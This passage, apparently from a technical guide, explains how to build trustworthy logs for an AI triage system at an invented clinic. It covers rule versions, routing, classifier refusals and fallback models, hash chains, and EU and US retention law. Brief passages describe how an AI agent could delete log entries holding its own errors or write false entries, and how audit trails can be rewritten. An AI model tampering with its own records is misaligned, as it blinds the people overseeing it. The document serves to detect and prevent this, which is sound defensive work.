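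The timing of a filter's intervention also matters. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a mode that sends a model's answer to the user in pieces while the filter is still checking it. The filter blocks the remaining pieces once it finds a problem, but the user may already have read the earlier ones. A log could therefore accurately record that the filter ran and intervened, even though the patient had seen the bad advice.

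The log should pair each declaration that a constraint was in force with a measured result that the system could produce only by applying the constraint or observing its effect.

| Declaration | Measured check |
|---|---|
| C7 is in force | C7 evaluated 10,000 of the day's 10,000 messages, and a test message about chest pain went to the urgent clinician |
| C11 screens every draft | C11 checked every character and finished before the draft appeared on the screen |
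| C12 forbids changes to the medication list | The medication system refused a trial change made with the model's login |
| The prompt forbids advice about doses | A separate program searched each draft for changes of dose |

A trial change should use an invented patient, in case the permission doesn't work. The check on drafts can also fail, because the search program may miss unusual wording. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues don't treat a prompt as an enforceable control, and neither should the clinic. If a limit matters and can be coded, it should be a coded rule as well as an instruction in the prompt. If it can't be coded, the record should mark it as "instructed, compliance unknown" instead of "in force".

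### Edits, emergencies and trials

Somebody may edit the phrases in C7 and leave the version number at 14. A hash computed from the loaded files would still change, provided that the phrases are inside the bundle. Open Policy Agent's revision might not, because it is text chosen by whoever publishes the bundle. The program also accepts small updates that change data without touching the rules, and these need not include a new revision. A programmer would probably store a list of phrases as data, so the clinic should record a hash of the data alongside the revision.

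A numbered version of an AWS guardrail is a fixed snapshot, but AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* (2026) also accepts "DRAFT" in the version field. People continue to edit drafts, so a log entry that gives the version as "DRAFT" doesn't show which settings applied at the time. The same configuration lets a customer turn off the trace while the filter keeps working. The simplest precaution is to forbid both draft versions and disabled traces in the live system.

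In an emergency, such as C11 holding back every draft at two in the morning, a technician should be able to switch off the constraint and get approval afterwards, but the change must be recorded immediately. Switching it off should create a new bundle with a new hash and require the technician to enter a name, a reason and an expiry time. Many systems instead use a flag that the program reads as it runs. If that flag is outside the bundle, every record made while C11 is off will carry the hash of a configuration in which it was on.

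A rule in trial mode is evaluated but not enforced. In an example from AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter has detected violence but its action is "NONE", because the customer is still testing it. Without the recorded action, a reader would think that the service had blocked the text. Google Cloud's *Auditing using constraints* recommends also switching established rules from blocking to warning or dry-run mode during work such as a platform upgrade. Someone then has to remember to switch them back, so each record should include the mode of every rule.

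### The constraint block for the misrouted message

The completed block for decision D-48213 might look like this.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Hash 9f3c…41e7, computed from the loaded files; all rules in blocking mode |
| Precedence | C7, C8, C3, C9; otherwise the model's route |
| C7, version 14 | Evaluated; no phrase matched; not triggered |
| C8, version 2 | Evaluated; no phrase matched; not triggered |
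| C3, version 5 | Evaluated; patient aged 58; not triggered |
| C9, version 3 | Evaluated; score for "routine" 0.91, minimum 0.80; not triggered |
| C11, version 6 | Checked 412 of 412 characters before display; not triggered |
| C12, version 1 | Model read the medication list once; attempted no changes |
| Prompt template 31 | Instruction about doses present; compliance unknown |
| Decisive constraint | None; the route was the model's own |
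| Measured check on C7 | 09:00: 25 of 25 test messages triggered the rule |

The third row shows that the clinic's rule for chest symptoms ran but did not flag a message about pressure behind the breastbone. The investigation therefore has to cover the rule as well as the receptionist's nine seconds, because the message should never have reached the receptionist as a routine draft.

The removal test doesn't help here, because removing a rule that didn't trigger leaves the route unchanged. The investigator has to substitute the earlier version. The hash leads to the bundle with version 14, and the previous bundle contains version 13. When the investigator runs the old list on the same message, the phrase "behind my breastbone" matches and the route becomes urgent clinician. The investigator can then compare the two lists to find the other missing phrases. Running the old list on every message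 in the log, which is called replay, would identify the other patients.

The last row is not reassuring, because the clinic's software had generated the 25 test messages from C7's current list. When the edit removed a phrase from the rule, it also removed the matching test. A separate list of test messages, written by clinicians and not changed along with the rule, could have exposed the fault at the first check after the edit.

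## Recording how each case was routed

The route is part of the decision because it determines which model, rule or person deals with a case. Two patients could receive the same advice to rest and take an antacid, one from a nurse who had read the message and the other from a model whose draft a receptionist approved in nine seconds. If the clinic logged only the advice, the two cases would look the same. The route also determines how long patients wait, so a wrong route can harm them even when the reply is correct.

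### Designing the categories

The clinic's four routes are its routing categories, and every message should fit exactly one. "Urgent" and "respiratory" would be bad categories to use together, because a message about severe breathlessness belongs in both and two programmers might file it differently. They overlap because "urgent" describes where the message goes and "respiratory" describes why. The clinic can avoid this by using the category only for the destination and recording the reason as a short code in a separate field. A message about a tight chest and trouble breathing then has one route, urgent clinician, and two reason codes, C7 and C8.

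The categories must also cover unplanned cases, since a message without a category is left out of every count. At the clinic, unusual messages take the "person only" route, and those that fit no existing reason get the code "other". Suppose that the model itself proposes "person only" for 130 messages a day and that 10 of them are coded "other". If that number rises to 50 within a month, somebody should read those messages. Patients may have started sending photographs of rashes without any text, which would need their own code.

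Codes also need to keep their meaning. If the clinic splits a code in two, it should create two new codes and retire the old one, because reusing it would make last year's counts misleading. Each record should include the version of the category definitions, and the clinic should keep a list that matches old codes to new ones.

### Proposed, taken and final routes

The clinic should record three routes for each message. The proposed route is the model's choice, the route taken is the queue where the system put the message after applying the rules, and the final route is where the message ended up after any override. The table uses invented figures to compare proposed and final routes on a normal day under version 13 of C7.

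| Model proposed | Final: routine | Final: same-day nurse | Final: urgent clinician | Final: person only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 6,910 | 380 | 70 | 200 | 7,560 |
| Same-day nurse | 50 | 1,620 | 30 | 60 | 1,760 |
| Urgent clinician | 0 | 30 | 510 | 10 | 550 |
| Person only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| Total | 6,960 | 2,030 | 610 | 400 | 10,000 |

Of the messages the model classified as routine, 70 ended up with an urgent clinician. These are the model's most dangerous errors. The route taken shows that C7 moved 60 of these messages and staff moved the other 10, which the table alone doesn't show.

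The 10 messages that the model classified as urgent but that went to the "person only" route are also worth checking. They concern children, so rule C3 overrides the model's choice. This is safe only if staff read the "person only" queue quickly.

The diagonal of the table, from top left to bottom right, contains the 9,170 messages whose final route matched the model's proposal. A rule or a person may still have intervened in some of these cases. For example, rule C9 sent 40 of the 6,910 routine messages to a nurse because the model's score was low, and the nurse returned them to the routine route.

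Under version 14 of C7, the 60 messages about chest symptoms move to the "routine" column unless staff catch them. Agreement between the model and the final route rises from 91.7% to 92.3%, so a manager who measured quality by agreement would think the system had improved slightly. The number of messages that move from routine to urgent falls from 70 to 10, which is a much clearer sign of trouble.

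### When a second model answers

A case can also move from one model to another, as in a public example from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Many of these models have safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and can decline them.

As Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains, a customer's software receives a refusal as a normal response, with the status code that means success on the web. The response gives "refusal" as its stop reason and usually names one of five policy categories:

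- "cyber", for requests that could help with cyberattacks;
- "bio", for requests that could enable biological harm;
- "frontier_llm", for help with developing competing AI models;
- "reasoning_extraction", for requests that the model reproduce its internal reasoning;
- "general_harms", for anything else that the usage policy covers.

The category can also be empty, which Anthropic describes as a normal value. Because a refusal returns a success status code, monitoring that counts errors will never detect it, and Anthropic advises customers to count refusals separately. If the clinic used a model with such a classifier, a patient's message about swallowing weedkiller might trigger it. The clinic's software could then report a success and show staff an empty draft.

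A customer can ask Anthropic to pass a declined request to another model, called a fallback. The customer can name up to three fallback models or accept the one Anthropic recommends for the category. Only a classifier's refusal triggers the fallback, so if the requested model is overloaded, the customer gets an error.

Customers who build their own software must switch the fallback on for each request. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, an Anthropic guide, warn that retry buttons and similar features often create their own requests and may omit the setting. A user could therefore get an answer to a question the first time and a refusal after pressing "retry".

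Three parts of the response help show which model answered. The "model" field names the model that produced the returned message, the "usage.iterations" list contains every attempt, and a "fallback" block marks the point where one model took over from another.

| What happened | Stop reason | Model named | Attempts listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested model declined and another answered | An ordinary one, such as the end of the turn | The one that answered | Both models |
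| Later message in the same conversation went straight to the fallback model | An ordinary one | The one that answered | Fallback model only |
| Every model declined | Refusal | The last one tried | All of them |

The second row describes what Anthropic calls sticky routing. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's system sends later messages in the conversation directly to the model that took over. No model has declined these messages, so the responses to them have no "fallback" block. An auditor who searched only for the blocks would miss these responses, so Bricken and colleagues recommend the list of attempts as the reliable check. The auditor must also read the stop reason, because the list includes a fallback attempt even if the fallback model refused too.

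Fallbacks are another reason for the clinic to record both the model requested and the model that answered. Bricken and colleagues point out that statistics based on the requested model are wrong whenever a fallback occurs. A clinic that used such statistics to compare two models would credit one with the other's answers.

### The category that Inspect could not report

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's program for testing AI models, records which model was requested, which model answered and how many requests the fallback served. But according to *Fallbacks*, a page of Inspect's documentation, Anthropic's interface "does not report the declining attempt's refusal category" when a fallback serves the request. The category is available only if the response ends in a refusal.

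Anthropic's current documentation contradicts this, since it shows the category inside the "fallback" block. The block in Bricken and colleagues' guide of 9 June 2026 has no such field, so UK AISI's note probably describes an earlier form of the response. The category will still be missing from logs of that period and from logs kept by software that discards the new field.

Without the category, an auditor knows that a classifier declined the request but not whether it flagged the request for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The auditor therefore can't tell which classifier stops too many harmless requests. The categories that remain in the log are also a biased sample. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for "reasoning_extraction", so under the default setting those requests end in refusals and keep their category. Suppose that classifiers decline 80 requests as "cyber" and 20 as "reasoning_extraction",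 and that a fallback model answers all 80 "cyber" requests. The log would contain only the 20 "reasoning_extraction" categories, although four-fifths of the declined requests were "cyber".

The gap also affects cost estimates. Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, depending on the category. Inspect can't identify these refusals when a fallback answers, so UK AISI warns that its estimates are too low for three of the categories.

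Test results can be similarly misleading when a model refuses a task and no fallback answers. By default, Inspect usually scores a refused task as zero, so a refusal looks the same as a failed attempt. UK AISI offers a setting that reports the refusal as an error instead.

### A safeguard that users could not see

All of these fields depend on the supplier's willingness to report what it did. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it promised in its announcement to inform users whenever a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training on its answers) fell back to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's system card, a long technical document, described another safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, which was "not visible to the user", as Fortune (2026) reported.

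Under this safeguard, Fable 5 still answered, but less effectively. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the original passage, which lists three possible methods: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity as it runs, and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

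No second model took over, so the requested model and the answering model were presumably the same in the customer's log. Even an engineer who had kept every field the interface returned couldn't have told whether weak advice came from Fable 5 being bad at the task or from Anthropic limiting it.

Critics objected, and Anthropic reversed the decision within days. "We're changing Fable 5's safeguards for frontier LLM development to make them visible," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic also apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, notes that an earlier version described the safeguard's initial form. The current "frontier_llm" category is the visible replacement for that safeguard.

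A supplier can disclose that it intervened and still withhold the exact trigger. It has some reason for secrecy, because a visible refusal helps an attacker to find the boundary and rephrase the request. The clinic has less reason to hide interventions from its own staff, who need to know when a rule or a second model has changed what they see.

### Deferral as a logged outcome

*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a model that gives one of three answers. YES means the evidence is sufficient to act, NO means it is sufficient to reject, and TBD ("to be decided") means it is not sufficient for either. A case marked TBD can go to a person or wait for more evidence.

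Many systems defer only when a model's confidence falls below a limit, as the clinic's rule C9 does. Chandrasekaran instead trained the model on examples whose correct answer was TBD, and then added thresholds that an organisation can adjust. If *p*(*y*) is the model's probability for label *y* and *τ*(*y*) is that label's threshold, the final label is

- the label with the highest probability, if *p*(*y*) ≥ *τ*(*y*) for at least one label;
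- TBD otherwise.

Suppose the model assigns a case probabilities of 0.55 for YES, 0.10 for NO and 0.35 for TBD. The final label is YES if every threshold is 0.50, but TBD if every threshold is 0.60. The label can change even when the model and the case don't, so an auditor who has only the final labels can't tell whether the model or the threshold changed. Chandrasekaran therefore stores the model's identifier, all three probabilities, the version of the threshold policy and the final label.

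The log should also identify the rule that combines these numbers. As written, the formula can select a label that failed its own threshold if the thresholds differ. Suppose the probabilities are YES 0.50, NO 0.35 and TBD 0.15, and the thresholds are 0.70 for YES, 0.30 for NO and 0.50 for TBD. NO reaches its threshold, so the first condition holds, but YES has the highest probability, so the system would act on YES. A programmer might well write the rule differently, and an auditor with only the thresholds could then reconstruct the wrong label.

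Chandrasekaran tested the model on 44,597 examples, mostly from public collections of sentence pairs. For example, "The manager approved one new project this quarter" doesn't show that the manager approved all new projects, so the correct label is TBD. The model chose the correct label 82.6% of the time. It was weakest on TBD, with an F1 score of 0.796 (F1 combines the share of the model's TBD labels that were correct with the share of true TBD cases it found). Of the 14,064 cases it should have deferred, it labelled 1,729 YES and 1,143 NO, so it gave a definite answer in about a fifth of the cases that lacked the evidence for one.

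The model's average confidence in those 1,729 wrong YES answers was 0.74, so many of them would have passed a moderate threshold. These results are weak evidence of how often such a model would fail on patients' messages, because Chandrasekaran didn't test it in a clinic or any other workplace. But they mean a log of deferrals can't serve as a list of the uncertain cases. For example, C9 didn't defer the message from the woman with pressure behind her breastbone, because the model was confident that it was routine.

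A deferral should have a reason code like any other route, because different causes need different fixes. If the code is "the model chose TBD", the model may need better evidence. If it is "no label reached its threshold", changing a setting may be enough.

### Tiers of human approval

When a system passes a case to a person, the log should show how much approval the case required. In *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) propose three tiers of approval for AI agents that help security teams at financial institutions.

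| Tier | Actions | What must exist before the agent proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reversible lookups, summaries and triage | Nothing |
| 2 | Medium-impact actions, reversible containment and draft notices to regulators | An analyst's countersignature |
| 3 | Severe or hard-to-reverse actions, and those that affect customers or bind the organisation legally | A named person's explicit approval, with a recorded justification |

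In their example, an email appears to impersonate a client and requests a transfer of €184,000. The agent rates the severity as medium and its confidence as 0.71, and proposes to hold the payment and draft a notice to the regulator. It could reverse both steps, so the case belongs in tier 2 and stops until an analyst signs.

The main agent assigns the tier from the type of action, its severity, how easily someone could reverse it and the agent's confidence. The log keeps the reasons. This record is essential because an agent that underestimates an action's severity also lowers the level of approval the action needs. Fatouros and colleagues plan to compare the agent's tiers with correct answers in prepared scenarios, but they have not yet run the evaluation, so nobody knows how often the agent would choose the right tier.

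The clinic would have to change the table before adopting it. Triage is in tier 1 because a security analyst can usually reclassify an alert later, but the harm from a delay at the clinic may be irreversible. The clinic might let the system move a message to a more urgent route by itself but require a nurse's signature to move one to a less urgent route.

### How routing logs mislead

A category can keep its name while its meaning changes. Anthropic updated the biology classifier for its Fable models on 6 August 2026 in its own products, with cloud services such as Amazon's to follow, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. In the meantime, the same label could come from different classifiers, depending on where a customer bought the service. A category's effect can also vary between models. Biology questions can cause a fallback from Opus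 5.5 but not from Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A company that moved its staff from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5 would see these fallbacks disappear even if staff asked the same questions. To detect such changes, customers should log the model and platform with each refusal, and the classifier's version if the supplier discloses it.

A new catch-all label can create a false trend. Bricken and colleagues listed three refusal categories in June, and Anthropic now lists five, including "general_harms". A chart of that label would rise from zero, even though some requests of the same kind might previously have had an empty category. Reviewers would learn little even from a real rise, because the label covers everything outside the four specific categories.

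Retries also distort counts. If one model declines a patient's message and another answers it, the log contains two attempts for one message. With sticky routing, if a classifier declines the first message of a ten-message conversation, the log may show only one refusal even though the fallback model answered all ten messages. The clinic should record with every attempt the identifier of the message it belongs to, and state in each report whether it is counting messages, attempts or conversations.

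Software may also record a route before the case has taken it. When a Claude model sends its answer in pieces, the first piece names the requested model. If a classifier stops that model partway, a fallback model can finish the answer, and a log that copied the name from the first piece would credit the wrong model. If the fallback model is too busy to answer, Anthropic's system returns the refusal with the name of a model the customer could try, and a poorly written program might log that name as the model that answered.

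The same thing could happen at the clinic if the system writes "urgent clinician" in the log at 09:12 and then loses its connection to the clinicians' queue. The log would show a correct route, but no clinician would see the message. The clinic should therefore make separate entries when the system chooses a route, when the message arrives in the queue and when somebody opens it. Only the queue's software should write the last two.

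### The routing block for the misrouted message

The routing block for decision D-48213 might look like this.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Category definitions | Version 6 |
| Proposed route | Routine draft reply |
| Route taken | Routine draft reply; reason code "model's choice"; no rule changed it |
| Final route | Routine draft reply; no override |
| Models | Requested model answered; one attempt; no refusal or fallback |
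| Deferral | None |
| Approval required | One member of staff, in any role |
| Carried out | Arrived in the staff queue at 09:12:11; opened at 09:40:02 |

All three routes agree, so the message is on the diagonal of the clinic's table with more than 6,900 others. A reviewer who looked only at disagreements between the model and the staff would never open it. The seventh row shows a weakness unrelated to C7. The clinic allowed anyone on the staff, including a receptionist without medical training, to approve a routine reply.

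## Keeping the log complete, unaltered and lawful

The record for the woman with pressure behind her breastbone now has all its blocks, but the investigator has only the clinic's assurance that it is the original. Somebody could have rewritten it after her complaint, or deleted the records of other patients whose messages were handled the same way. The clinic should look for missing records before it protects the log, because protection would also preserve any gaps.

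### Checking that every decision has a record

The simplest check for missing records uses sequence numbers. If the log contains messages M-77119 and M-77121 but not M-77120, a record is missing. The patient portal should assign the numbers as messages arrive, before the routing system handles them. If the logging program assigned them, a decision that never reached that program wouldn't get a number, so there would be no gap. Sequence numbers can't reveal a loss at the end of the log. If the day's last 30 records disappear, the remaining numbers still have no gap.

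Reconciliation can find such losses because it compares the log with lists that other programs made independently. The clinic has the portal's list of messages received and each queue's list of arrivals. Suppose the portal received 10,000 messages on a normal day under version 13 of C7, and the log and the queues' lists compare as follows.

| Route | Decision records | Arrivals in the queue | Arrived without a record | Recorded but never arrived |
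|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine draft reply | 6,980 | 7,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Same-day nurse | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Urgent clinician | 600 | 597 | 0 | 3 |
| Person only | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9,980 | 9,997 | 20 | 3 |

The remaining 9,977 messages were both logged and received. The three urgent messages need immediate attention because no clinician has received them, although the log shows the correct route. The 20 routine messages reached the staff, so those patients may be fine, but nobody could later reconstruct how the system handled them. Perhaps a server restarted before saving their records.

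The clinic has to compare individual messages as well as totals. The totals here differ by only 17 because the two faults partly cancel out. If 20 urgent messages had failed to arrive instead of three, both totals would have been 9,980, and comparing them would have revealed neither fault.

The clinic can also check the replies its messaging service has sent against the decision records. A reply with no matching record reached the patient outside the logged process. The lists being compared must be independent, because if the queue's software copied its arrivals from the decision log, the two would match even if the log were incomplete.

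Version 14 of C7 would pass all of these checks even though 60 messages are in the wrong queue. Every message has a record and arrives in the queue that the record names.

### When logging stops

A daily reconciliation may find a failure almost a day late, so the clinic also needs an alarm that sounds when expected records don't arrive. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not occur, so a missing record counts as an event.

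Choosing how long a silence should trigger the alarm is harder. The clinic receives about seven messages a minute on average. If messages arrive independently at that rate, the chance of receiving none in a particular minute is *e*⁻⁷, or about 0.09%, and the chance of receiving none in two minutes is less than one in a million. Two silent minutes at midday would therefore almost certainly mean a fault. But if only 12 messages an hour arrive at night, the chance of two silent minutes is *e*⁻⁰·⁴, or 67%, and the same alarm would go off repeatedly when nothing was wrong.

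The clinic can avoid this problem by sending a test message through the system every minute and raising an alarm if its record doesn't appear. The test records need a label so that nobody counts them as patients. The alarm should run on a separate machine, because a crashed server can't send an alert.

The clinic must also decide in advance whether the system should stop or continue while logging is down. The choice depends on the harm that could come from leaving patients' messages waiting or from letting the system make decisions that nobody can check. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard for AI system logs, requires the technical documentation to specify how failures are handled, such as what the system does when the log's memory is full.

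A local buffer often makes the choice unnecessary. The routing server saves records on its own disk until the log is available again. At 20 kilobytes a record, one gigabyte holds 50,000 records, or five days of messages. The system should save each record before it moves the message. If it crashes between the two steps, the log will have a record of a message that hasn't arrived, and reconciliation will show that a patient is waiting. If it moved the message first, a crash could leave an action without a record.

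If the buffer fails too, the model should stop drafting replies, because a patient can usually wait an hour for a routine answer. C7 should keep sending messages to the urgent clinician without a log, because an unrecorded urgent message is much better than a delayed one. Staff would have to read everything else themselves, and they couldn't do this for long because about 417 messages arrive in an average hour.

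### Making alterations visible

Suppose that, after the complaint, somebody at the clinic changes the patient's route in the log from "routine draft reply" to "urgent clinician", so that the clinicians appear to have ignored her. A hash chain can reveal the change. The program computes the hash of each entry from the entry's contents joined to the previous entry's hash. If *H* is the hash function and *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ are three entries, then

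*h*₁ = *H*(*e*₁)

*h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁ joined to *e*₂)

*h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂ joined to *e*₃)

The four-character hashes in the table are invented. Real hashes are much longer, so that nobody can find a different text with the same hash.

| Entry | Original contents | Original hash | Hash after the change to D-48213 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-48212 | Same-day nurse | 5c1a | 5c1a |
| D-48213 | Routine draft reply | e07b | 3f68 |
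| D-48214 | Routine draft reply | 92d4 | b11e |

An auditor recalculates the hashes in order. If someone changed only the text of D-48213, the auditor gets 3f68 where the log has e07b, and knows that somebody altered that entry or its hash. The recalculated hash of D-48214 also differs from the one in the log, although that entry's contents are the same, because it depends on the hash of D-48213.

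But the culprit may also be able to replace the hashes. If the log now contains 3f68 and b11e, the auditor's calculations all match it and the change goes unnoticed. A hash chain alone therefore detects accidental damage and edits by someone who can change the entries but not the hashes, but it doesn't detect edits by an administrator who can change both. An administrator can also delete entries from the end of the log undetected, because the shorter chain is still valid.

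To close this gap, the clinic can send its latest hash to an outside party, such as an external auditor or a public timestamping service. Suppose the auditor received 92d4 at ten o'clock. Anyone who recalculates the hash from the altered log gets b11e, and the clinic can't change the auditor's copy to match. A match would prove that the entries up to D-48214 haven't changed since ten o'clock. Nobody can learn anything about the patients' messages from the hash, so the clinic can publish it freely.

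An administrator could still rewrite entries made since the last published hash, so publishing more often leaves fewer entries open to change. With hourly publication, those entries might cover about 400 messages. The clinic would have published a hash within an hour of the patient's message, five days before she complained.

A hash chain is awkward for checking a single record. To connect D-48213 to a hash published at the end of the day, the auditor needs every later entry up to that point, including those of other patients. A Merkle tree needs much less. The program hashes every entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. With four entries whose separate hashes are *a*₁ to *a*₄, the calculation is

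left = *H*(*a*₁ joined to *a*₂)

right = *H*(*a*₃ joined to *a*₄)

root = *H*(left joined to right)

To prove that the second entry is in the log, the clinic gives the auditor that entry and the hashes *a*₁ and "right". The auditor computes *a*₂ from the entry, then "left", then the root, and compares the root with the published one. For a day's 10,000 entries, the auditor needs only 14 hashes besides the entry, because a tree with 14 levels of pairing can hold up to 2¹⁴, or 16,384, entries. The patient's lawyer could check that her record is in the log without seeing anyone else's. The clinic can use a similar method to prove to outsiders that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged, which means it has only added to the log.

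None of these methods can prove that an entry was true when the clinic wrote it, or that every decision was recorded. If the software recorded that the receptionist's screen displayed the patient's message when it had failed to load, the hash would still protect the false entry. In the reconciliation example, a chain of the 9,980 records would be valid even though 20 of the 10,000 decisions were never recorded. Finding those 20 requires comparing the log with an independent list.

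### Keeping the system away from its own log

A system that can change its own log can destroy the evidence of its faults, even if nobody intends it to. A clean-up script might delete the oldest files when a disk fills up. An AI agent with permission to run commands might be asked to clear error messages and delete the log entries that contain them. An intruder who took over the routing server would also have a motive to edit the log.

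The routing system should therefore send its events to a separate collector program that runs under a different login. The collector adds its own timestamp and hash to each entry and stores it. It accepts new entries but no edits or deletions, and the routing system's login gives no access to the stored files. The ISO/IEC draft allows this arrangement, since the logging components and storage it describes can be outside the AI system.

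Separation stops the system from changing old entries, but not from sending false new ones. A fault in the routing system could make it report that C7 had run when it hadn't, and the collector would store the report. The clinic can reduce this risk by also collecting evidence from other sources. The queues already report their own arrivals, and if all traffic to and from the model passes through a gateway (a program that forwards requests and answers), the gateway can log what the model received and returned.

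The same separation should apply to people. Someone who can edit C7 shouldn't be able to delete the records of what C7 did, and the log's administrator shouldn't be able to change the rules. A small clinic with only one technician for both jobs could pay an outside company to store the log, or at least send the hashes to somebody the technician doesn't control.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

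Article 12 of the AI Act requires every high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the recorded events must be relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- monitoring by the provider after the system is on the market;
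- monitoring of the system's operation by the deployer.

A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. If the clinic bought its routing system, the seller would be the provider and the clinic would be the deployer. If the clinic built the system for itself, it would be both provider and deployer.

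Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article gives only the purposes the logs must serve. It doesn't mention active constraints, refusals or protection against alteration. aai-institute's *record keeping*, a guide to the article, advises organisations to use the risk assessment and the intended purpose to decide what data to log. A clinic whose risk assessment includes missed heart attacks would have good reason to log the version of C7 and every message that triggers it.

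Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 gives deployers a matching duty. Providers that are financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

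Six months is a short time to keep medical records, since the clinic would have to keep the record of the woman's 4 March message only until early September. She complained within days, but a patient whose message about a lump got a routine reply might not be diagnosed with cancer until the following year. The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" probably require the clinic to keep such records for longer, although the Act doesn't specify how much longer.

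None of these duties applies yet. Under a July 2026 amendment to the Act, systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III must comply from 2 December 2027. Systems that are high-risk because they are, or are part of, a product regulated by the laws listed in Annex I must comply from 2 August 2028. The clinic's system could belong to either group, because Annex III includes triage systems for emergency patients and the Annex I laws cover medical devices.

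Several provisions of the amended Act make the position less simple than the two dates suggest:

- A system already in use before its date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A new phrase in C7 would probably not count, but a replacement of the whole model might. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
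- The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law already gives equal protection. It can then limit duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for some products, including the logging duties in Articles 12 and 19. Article 26 is outside that range, so deployers would still have to keep their logs.
- The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, can order organisations under its direct supervision to retain any data it considers necessary to assess compliance. It can fine those that refuse.

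### Two unfinished standards

An organisation that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. A harmonised standard is one that the EU has requested and then cited in its Official Journal. Two standards are meant to provide this presumption for logging. ISO/IEC 24970 gives the technical requirements, and prEN 18229-1, the CEN draft, connects them to Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this as a deliberate division of labour between the international and European bodies.

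Neither standard was final in June 2026, when Smith reported that the international text had just reached its last draft stage and the European one had gone out for comment. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body, numbers the international text ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the European version as a final draft. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports only one published harmonised standard. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, identifies it as EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management under Article 17 and so gives no presumption of conformity with the logging requirements.

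EN 18229-1 is scheduled for publication on 30 May 2027 and the European version of 24970 on 14 June 2027, about six months before the earlier of the Act's two deadlines. The clinic shouldn't rely on this timetable, because the European bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, the missing standards were one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

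The ISO/IEC draft of November 2025 makes risk the main basis for deciding which events to detect and log. The organisation must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation, identify its needs for confidentiality and integrity, and state how long it keeps the logs. Entries should have time stamps accurate enough for the purpose and, where feasible, appear in the order the events happened.

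The draft groups the events that trigger a log entry under normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German association for electrical engineering, describes what the log must record about an error, including the failed operation, any retries or fallback, whom the system notified and how it recovered. Most of these triggers would not have helped with C7, because the 60 misrouted messages caused no error and weren't outliers or attacks. But the draft's triggers also include ordinary user requests and their outcomes, so a clinic that used those would have a record of each message.

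The CEN draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. That reconstruction must let an authority or the provider verify that the system conformed to the version put on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The clinic could hardly show this without recording rule versions, because versions 13 and 14 of C7 both produce valid routes. The draft also requires providers to reassess which events to log as circumstances change.

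The CEN draft can require providers to keep logs for longer than the Act's six months. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs long enough for somebody to identify the harm and trace its cause. For the patient with the lump, that could mean years. The final text may differ, since CEN has so far only sent the draft out for comment.

### Two rules in the United States

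The United States has no general federal law on logging AI decisions, but some sector-specific rules set longer retention periods than the AI Act. Employment discrimination regulations from California's Civil Rights Council have required employers since October 2025 to keep data from automated-decision systems for four years. The data includes anything the system used or produced, such as applicants' information and the resulting scores, and any data used to customise the system for that employer. The rule does not cover the clinic's patient messages, but it would apply to a Californian clinic that used a model to rank job applicants.

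Regulation B, which implements the federal law against discrimination in lending, applies whether or not a lender uses AI. For 25 months after notifying a consumer of its decision, the lender must keep the application and the recorded information used to evaluate it. A model's score seems to be part of that information if a loan officer relied on it.

Both regimes also require organisations to keep relevant records beyond the normal period once they know of certain complaints or investigations. Automatic deletion therefore needs a hold, a setting that exempts particular records until the case is over. If the clinic deleted messages after a fixed period without a hold, it could destroy evidence during an investigation.

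### How long to keep patients' messages

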